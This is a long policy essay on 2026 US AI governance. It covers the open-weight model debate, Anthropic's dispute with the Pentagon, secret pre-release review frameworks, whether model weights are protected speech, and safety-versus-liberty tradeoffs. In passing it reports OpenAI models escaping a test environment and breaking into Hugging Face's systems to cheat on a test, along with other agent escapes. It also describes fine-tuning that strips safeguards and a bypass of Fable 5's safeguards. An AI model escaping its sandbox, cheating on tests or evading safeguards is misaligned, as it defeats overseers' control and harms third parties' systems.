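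On 24 July technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories and credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) credits Nvidia. Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. The letter does not mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out, although a Chinese model prompted it.

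Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement on the company's website, denying that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not the weights were public. His second was that people would misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help with this either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

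| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the government ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Do they widen access, competition and customers' control? | Yes | Yes, though he limits the gain in competition to some uses |
| Can a developer control a model after publishing it? | No | No |
| How should the law treat distillation? | Targeted measures against unlawful copying | Targeted measures against industrial-scale copying |
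| Does openness make safeguards better? | Yes, by letting more people find and fix flaws | Not necessarily |
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | Yes, in cybersecurity | Not necessarily, and probably not in biology |

### Safeguards, defenders and tests

Amodei described the claims he rejected in stronger terms than the signatories had used. He denied that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories had written that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. The two sides still disagree, partly because they have different safeguards in mind.

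Outsiders who can examine a model may find flaws that its maker missed and help make it safer, but an attacker can ignore the improvements and keep the old copy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested the usual protections against such an attacker before the company published its open model, gpt-oss. They retrained a copy to comply with harmful requests, and it then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report predicts that most users will lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, but warns about the few who have both. Amodei has the better argument about that minority, since developers' methods for making safeguards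 permanent are still immature.

The signatories have better evidence that open models help defenders, at least in cybersecurity. In July 2026 some OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the work because it involved sending real attack code that might have come from a criminal. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Uren, who tells this story, also expects open models to be capable of a similar attack before long.

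Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in an emergency. The signatories' argument was about hackers, so his example doesn't refute them, and the Hugging Face case doesn't refute him. Wide access may well help defenders in software security but attackers in biology. If so, a government that sets one rule for open weights has to decide which danger matters more.

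Amodei would decide the question with tests before release, the same for open and closed models. These tests would still restrict open models more. A company whose closed model fails can add monitoring, restrict who may use it and then release it. A developer who wants to publish weights cannot do this, so a failed test may mean no release at all. That is a reasonable basis for the charge in Techdirt's headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Amodei could answer that the tests should prevent developers from publishing the weights of a model that is safe only under supervision.

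### How much risk open weights add

The useful measure here is marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. The result depends on the comparison, because a new open model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can do with existing open models.

AI gives beginners substantial help with biology on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who had only the internet answered about 5 percent of questions correctly, while those who also had AI answered over 17 percent correctly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested laboratory work, which is more demanding. It randomly assigned novices to use either AI or the internet alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, and the AI group was not significantly more likely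 to complete the whole sequence. These studies concern AI in general, but someone with an open-weight model could get the same help without anyone monitoring them.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works on terrorists' use of technology, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, against what a competent person could find online in a similar time. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, about a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. The two safest models were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, so being open or closed did not determine how a model did. But two models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. The testers asked each question once and did not press after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more help.

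Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, assuming an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, an open model. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add very little risk, and OpenAI published it.

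OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same malicious fine-tuning it gave gpt-oss, so it probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. Comparing a new model with those already released has a more serious weakness if many developers do it. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models can each add very little risk and together add a great deal.

UK AISI estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before criminals can get the same abilities without safeguards.

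Kimi K3 was stronger at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets its operator run any code they choose, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger only to small, poorly protected organisations. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

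The clearest harm so far is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People now make it most often with modified open-weight image models, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). For weapons, the Centre for Future Generations had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by February 2026, though it cautioned against taking this as proof of safety. Evaluators could learn much more about the added risk by systematically comparing open models with existing tools, but most still do not, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The evidence so far suggests that most individual releases added little risk, but that doesn't justify assuming the same of a future open model that matches today's best closed ones.

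### Whether weights are speech

American courts may have to decide whether publishing weights is protected speech under the First Amendment. If it is, a law against publishing a model could face strict scrutiny, the test that Montana wrote into its Right to Compute Act, and the government would need much better evidence of marginal risk than it has now. If it isn't, Congress would have far more freedom to restrict publication.

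Defenders of open weights can point to the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when a federal court treated source code as speech. An article on the legal site Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the public's right to receive information, which would protect a model's users as well as its developer.

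Opponents reply that weights don't communicate anything to anyone. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a model's answers aren't the speech of anyone with a right to speak, because AI has no constitutional rights and neither the developer nor the user has composed or foreseen the answers. He still grants them some protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and in using AI for their own speech, but he thinks courts should apply a looser test than strict scrutiny. His argument applies only indirectly to weights: if a model's answers aren't protected speech, it is harder to see why the numbers that generate them would be.

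Salib notes that the First Amendment covers only speakers within American jurisdiction, so Moonshot could not invoke it from Beijing to protect Kimi K3. American companies that wanted to run the model would have to rely on their own interest in hearing or using it, which he thinks has weaker protection.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if courts did protect weights, it says, they could uphold a licensing scheme as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement of advance approval that courts accept if the procedure is fair enough. Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the paper as a starting point for further work.

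Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible advice for legislators, since a scheme without those protections might not survive a ruling that weights are speech. Legislators may face other obstacles too. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models at all.

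### Who gains from restrictions

Restrictions on open models would help companies that sell closed ones. This was Sacks's main accusation, and a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. Anthropic is the easiest target because it has never released an open-weight model and officials accuse Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Amodei agreed that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said that this "has never been my goal".

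Some of Anthropic's conduct supports him. The tests he proposed would apply to Anthropic's own models. The company also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state impose civil penalties, while OpenAI backed a weaker version, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. But a crackdown on distillation would directly protect Anthropic's products, and compulsory tests would be easier for a company that already tests its models than for a new rival.

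The letter's signatories have financial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. OpenAI signed the letter even though it had been warning officials about powerful open models. Since both sides stand to make money, their motives are not evidence of how dangerous the weights are. But those motives are a good reason not to let any of these companies decide which models pass a safety test.

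In August the White House adopted a framework for reviewing models before release, but it does not cover open-weight models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials did not settle how to treat Chinese models. In November the Commerce Department announced new export restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from training models in data centres abroad. The restrictions limit Chinese developers' ability to build models but do not stop Americans from downloading them, which is close to what Amodei had asked for.

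## Government control over which models are released

Officials in Washington had already begun to decide when American companies could release closed models while they were arguing about Chinese open-weight ones. As late as March 2026, the White House had asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), the plan in effect recognised a right to compute. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute welcomed it. By June he was warning against government control of AI, and a company that had long asked for government oversight was objecting to the form it took.

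### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The first clash was over how the government uses AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations over military use, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding on the target. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

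The talks failed in February 2026. By March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned the company across the government. Officials accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law.

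On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. But the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

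On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It does not revive the ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic.

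Katsas's worry that a customer depends on a supplier who can change the product also comes up in the dispute over open weights. The Pentagon could have solved that problem by choosing another supplier, which is why the wider punishment looked to Lin like retaliation. The case doesn't fit the usual choice between safety and freedom, because Anthropic's safety limits would have protected Americans from surveillance by their own government, which wanted the limits removed.

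### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at hacking that it would not immediately release it to the public. The White House drafted an executive order in response. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June Trump privately signed a weaker version.

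The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary review that works like this:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model.
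4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the public may wait longer. The review covers the misuse of models for cyberattacks but not loss of control. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

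Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models under Trump's executive order on government access to frontier AI (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order starts to build one.

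### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Export controls are normally a nonproliferation tool for keeping technology from foreigners, but this one also took a product away from Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

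The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. This is an argument from marginal risk, and a good one if the tests were sound. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results, while the government has published no evidence of its own. Officials also had some reason for caution. Anthropic admits that someone will probably find a method that defeats its safeguards broadly, and three days after a launch it is hard to know whether a small bypass will lead to a larger one.

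Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) described the situation between the company and the administration as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic pointed out that governments still had no agreed standard for when a bypass justifies action, so it was hard for other developers to know how to avoid the same controls.

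Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public. The government had requested the limited launch, and OpenAI told officials who the partners were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The list of partners was not public and nobody could apply to join it, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

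The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI began the public launch on 9 July after the administration approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were involved. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the process a "collaborative back and forth" and argued that a company with powerful models needs to be confident in its safety claims or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

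### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They met the deadline but would not disclose the review's contents or who had seen them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, because the biggest developers have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

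Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, asked for the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it objected that the government had disclosed neither the legal basis of the framework nor the companies taking part. The government agreed to a narrower request in September, but on 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found. The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that officials withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

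### Why analysts call it licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government now licenses models in practice. The administration has the powers of a licensing authority because it sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. Companies could refuse in theory, but the export controls showed them what the government can do. They also face pressure from customers. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), critics of the order say large businesses might not buy a model that has not passed federal review.

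The letter of 12 June did not strictly contradict the order's promise not to license, although Conner calls it a "stark contradiction". The promise applies only to the section on the voluntary review, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

The evidence that officials coerced OpenAI is also indirect. No company is publicly known to have refused a review and suffered for it. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch and still lost access to its own market. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that this happened because Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. If so, developers may have learned that cooperation is not enough and that disagreeing with officials is dangerous. That would give officials more power than a rule would.

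A published licensing law would differ in several ways.

| | A published licensing law | American practice in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A statute passed by Congress | An order that disclaims licensing, and existing export powers |
| Which models need approval | A definition that anyone can read | A classified benchmark |
| What a developer must show | Published requirements | Known only to officials and the companies they have told |
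| Time allowed | A deadline for officials to decide | Up to 30 days of access, with no public duty to decide |
| If officials say no | Written reasons and an appeal to a court | A letter without details, and an order that gives nobody a right to sue under it |
| Early access | Criteria that any organisation can try to meet | An unpublished list |

Developers would still lose negative liberty under such a law, perhaps more of it, since a statute might cover more companies and be harder to reverse. But they would gain non-domination, because officials would be much less able to reward friends or punish critics.

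Conner gives two examples of how much room officials now have for favoritism. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but under the present system the public might never find out if it did.

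### Objections from liberty and defences of early involvement

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is mainly concerned about speech. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers expression that the Constitution protects. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, explains that an unreleased model earns nothing, so an official who can hold it back can extract concessions, which could include changes to the model's output. Lin's finding of retaliation makes this worry more than theoretical, though the appeals court saw no retaliation in its own case.

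Dean Ball, who served in the Trump administration, argued as soon as Trump signed the June order that it was an involuntary licensing system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by FAI, a Washington think tank, he wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he also argued that each week of delay is expensive because developers recover their costs in the few months before rivals catch up, and that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world. OpenAI was hiring Ball around that time, so his argument about costs also suited his new employer. His complaint about the missing requirements is easier to check, and officials have published nothing since that answers it.

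Those who defend early government involvement argue mainly that officials who see a model before release may find a dangerous ability while there is still time to fix software or add safeguards. They mostly don't defend the secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the same benefit but warns that the voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or 30 days proves too short. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, sees those gaps as a reason to compel companies. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, he called voluntary reports from companies insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting and "well-defined government response capabilities". Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might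 have done the same.

### The staff letter on pacing

In late July, employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic asked the government to go further. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,324 signatories by the Internet Governance Project's count. They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the United States to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

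The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development if it became necessary, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, they did not ask anyone to stop. They also proposed building on existing work to monitor releases, which the Internet Governance Project takes to mean the June order. If that is right, the order is an awkward basis for their proposal. They feared loss of control, but officials had designed the review to measure hacking ability, so a model could pass it easily and still be hard to control.

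The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who favour open markets, thinks Anthropic's position in particular is incoherent, because the company wants China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while denying it advanced chips. The two aims are in tension but not contradictory. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while keeping their technology from each other.

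### Government ownership

Some politicians want the government to own part of the companies as well as review their models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Senior Trump officials also held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or sharing profits. Altman confirmed on the day of GPT-5.6's public launch that OpenAI's talks were continuing.

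In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer opposes every version of government ownership. He argues that political decisions would replace competition, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Supporters of ownership could answer that AI companies already hold great power over the public, and that a public stake would give citizens some say in how that power is used. This is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker when the government also approves releases. A government with shares in OpenAI would make money by approving OpenAI's models quickly and its rivals' models slowly, and an unpublished framework would make this favouritism hard to detect.

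### An alliance against executive power

Safety advocates and libertarians share an interest in limiting these government powers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to publish its framework. Secret rules keep libertarians from checking whether officials held a model back because of its developer's opinions, and safety advocates from checking whether officials tested a model properly before clearing it. Both could also support Anthropic against the Pentagon without compromising their own positions, since the limits in dispute restrained the state.

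They disagree about what should happen once the rules are public. Protect Democracy wants rigorous testing of frontier models, Anthropic wants a statutory power to block unsafe ones, and Conner would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. Thierer objects to officials steering the technology at all, so he would oppose even a carefully drafted licensing law that would satisfy the others.

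The two sides also disagree about what to do before Congress acts. Someone who expects AI to escape control within a few years may accept arbitrary government power over releases if the alternative is no power at all. The staff who signed the pacing letter were willing to build on the existing review even though nobody outside the government and a few companies could read its terms. Someone who fears the government more would rather it had no such power until the limits are in law, even at the risk that a dangerous model comes out first.

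## When safety and freedom really conflict

Government control of AI releases before Congress acts involves a real conflict, because neither side has an option that provides both safety and limits on the state. But people also describe many rules as a choice between safety and freedom when a different rule would provide more of both. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, complain that public debate mostly treats AI policy as a zero-sum game between safety and innovation. One of their examples is Vance's remark in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future. Another example fits less well, because Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned that the European Commission's plan to loosen its digital rules would threaten both "public safety and fundamental rights".

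### Policies that no other policy beats

Economists can tell a real conflict from a badly chosen rule by giving every policy two numbers, its expected harm and its burden. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of a disaster causing 10,000 units of harm counts as 100. The burden is the share of lawful uses that the policy restricts. Each policy is then a point on a graph with expected harm on one axis and burden on the other, and the ideal policy would be at the corner where both are zero.

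If one policy has less harm and less burden than another, there is no reason to choose the worse one. The policies that no other policy beats on both counts form a line called the Pareto frontier, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Safety and freedom conflict only along that line, where less harm always means more burden. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Expected harm | Lawful uses restricted (%) | Policy that beats it on both counts |
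| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 100 | 0 | None |
| Testing of models above a capability threshold | 45 | 5 | None |
| Identity checks for hazardous functions | 35 | 10 | None |
| Licensing of all models | 40 | 60 | Identity checks |
| A ban | 20 | 90 | None |

On these figures, general licensing is a mistake however much or little a person cares about liberty. Identity checks, which would make users prove who they are before a model helps with something like attack code, prevent more harm than licensing and restrict a sixth as many lawful uses. Someone who compared licensing only with testing would miss this, because licensing prevents slightly more harm than testing and so would look like a sacrifice of freedom for safety.

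The choice among the other four policies depends on how much extra harm a person would accept to spare one percent of lawful uses. Moving from no rule to testing prevents 55 units of harm and restricts 5 percent of lawful uses, which is 11 units for each percentage point. Moving from testing to identity checks prevents 2 units per point, and moving from identity checks to a ban prevents less than 0.2. Someone who would accept 1.5 units should therefore choose identity checks, and someone who would accept 5 should choose testing. Only a person who would accept more than 11 should want no rule, and only one who would accept almost none should want the ban. People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about which policy to choose.

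The verdict on licensing depends on how accurate the estimates are. If identity checks left 42 units of harm instead of 35, they would no longer beat licensing on both safety and freedom, but licensing would still restrict another 50 percent of lawful uses to prevent 2 more units of harm.

### Posner and Vermeule's tradeoff thesis

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule used this kind of graph, with liberty on one axis and security on the other, to defend the powers that the American government took after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the frontier, they wrote, "any increase in security will require a decrease in liberty, and vice versa". They argued that people value security more when a threat grows, so a rational government gives up some liberty for a larger gain in security. They concluded that officials should have wide latitude in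 emergencies and that judges should not second-guess them. The legal blogger Josh Blackman points out in *The Social Cost Frontier* (2011) that anyone who accepts the curve has to give up slogans like "liberty is priceless" and "security at all costs".

Few people dispute that such a curve exists, and a contributor to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) called it "unassailable". The claim that governments are usually on it already needs evidence. If they are, anyone who asks for more liberty is also asking for less security. Posner and Vermeule accept that officials could sometimes improve one without reducing the other, but they think advanced democracies rarely overlook such chances. Their evidence is that civil liberties groups and pro-security groups seldom unite against a government policy, as they presumably would if it harmed both liberty and security.

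Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, gives examples of governments overlooking these chances. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials did not inspect 95 percent of them, although checking cargo has almost no effect on civil liberties. In Britain, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, but the authorities did not detain British suspects this way. The country's highest court ruled against the policy in December 2004. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, reasoned that if the authorities did not need to lock up the British suspects, they did not need to lock up the foreign ones either.

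Macdonald thinks governments keep restrictions like this because ministers fear blame if they lift one and an attack follows. Officials who review AI models have the same incentive. If they clear a model that later helps an attacker, everyone will know, but few people will notice if they hold back a harmless one.

Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that these critics have not refuted the thesis, because it allows for policies that fall short of the frontier. He is right, but his reply weakens the case for deferring to officials. If governments often fall short, someone has to identify these policies, and in Britain judges did. Posner and Vermeule's own sign of a bad policy has also appeared in the AI dispute, since groups from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to publish its review framework. By that test, the secrecy probably reduces both liberty and safety.

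It is also hard to know where the frontier lies. *On trading off security and liberty* (2011), a blog post replying to an earlier version of Vermeule's article, argues that the frontier may not be smooth. At some point, such as the start of warrantless surveillance of citizens, a modest gain in security might require a drastic loss of liberty. The jump from identity checks to a ban in the invented example is such a point. The blogger thinks people can rarely calculate these tradeoffs well, and so would lean toward keeping the liberties they already have.

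### Waldron on whose liberty and whose safety

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts that some tradeoff is necessary but distrusts the image of a balance. In an October 2007 essay for The New York Review of Books, he begins with a driver who has to wear a seatbelt and so gives up a little freedom for more safety. Airport screening is similar, because every passenger bears the inconvenience and is safer for it. But suppose a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and complains until the airline removes them. The men lose liberty for the sake of other people's safety, if anyone is safer at all. Waldron calls this "a game of majorities and minorities".

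The minority can lose safety as well. In July 2005 London police, trying to protect the public, shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician they had mistaken for a terrorist. Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, names Posner and Vermeule among those who add up gains and losses across different people as though one person were choosing among his own goods. He thinks rights exist to set an outer limit on what others may demand of a person, so people should not simply weigh them against other interests.

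A defender of the graph can reply that potential victims have rights too, and that an analyst can estimate each group's burden separately. Waldron himself accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, though not the ban on torture. Separate estimates would at least show who bears the burden, but they would not settle how much a majority may take from a minority. Under Posner and Vermeule's method of maximising the total, that question poses no special problem.

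His distinction helps sort AI rules. A test that every powerful model must pass before release is fairly close to airport screening, because developers and users also live in the society it protects. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, is closer to the flight. Baroness Hale's reasoning is relevant because an American criminal could have used the same weakness in the model's safeguards. Officials could answer that they were worried about foreign governments, but they published no reasons. Limits on open-weight models fall in between. Everyone would share the protection against a pandemic, but the dissident who is afraid to send her plans to a company's server would give up much more than most users.

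### Whether the safety arrives

Waldron's essay reviews *Less Safe, Less Free*, in which the lawyers David Cole and Jules Lobel argue that Americans gave up liberties after 2001 and became less safe. The Justice Department had boasted of charging 401 people with "terrorism-related" offences and deporting more than 515. Cole and Lobel find that many of the charges were for ordinary immigration offences or false statements on forms. The FBI does not allow the deportation of terrorism suspects, so Cole and Lobel infer that the authorities had cleared the deported people of terrorism. They also argue that mass detention and abusive interrogation alienated the communities and foreign governments whose help the United States needed.

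Macdonald makes a similar point about national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records. Requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to 47,000 in 2005, and agents spent much effort on people with only weak links to an investigation. He suggests that a stricter legal threshold might have improved security by making the bureau concentrate its efforts.

Waldron was careful about how much Cole and Lobel had shown. There had been no successful terrorist attack on American soil since September 2001, apart from the anthrax letters that month. The administration could take this as proof that its methods worked, and sceptics as proof that the threat was never large. The lack of attacks was awkward for Cole and Lobel, who thought the methods made an attack more likely. Disputes over AI will probably run into the same difficulty. If a country licenses AI models and no catastrophe follows, supporters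 will credit the licences and opponents will say there was nothing to prevent.

According to Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, Waldron traces much of the pressure to curtail liberties to a desire for a striking response to a threat, so some people may want a restriction mainly for its symbolism. Sagar adds that secrecy keeps citizens from judging whether giving up liberty for security is worthwhile. They need to know how likely an attack is and whether the restriction would help, but the officials who want the restriction also decide what to disclose. Americans face much the same problem with the classified benchmark and the unpublished framework for AI models.

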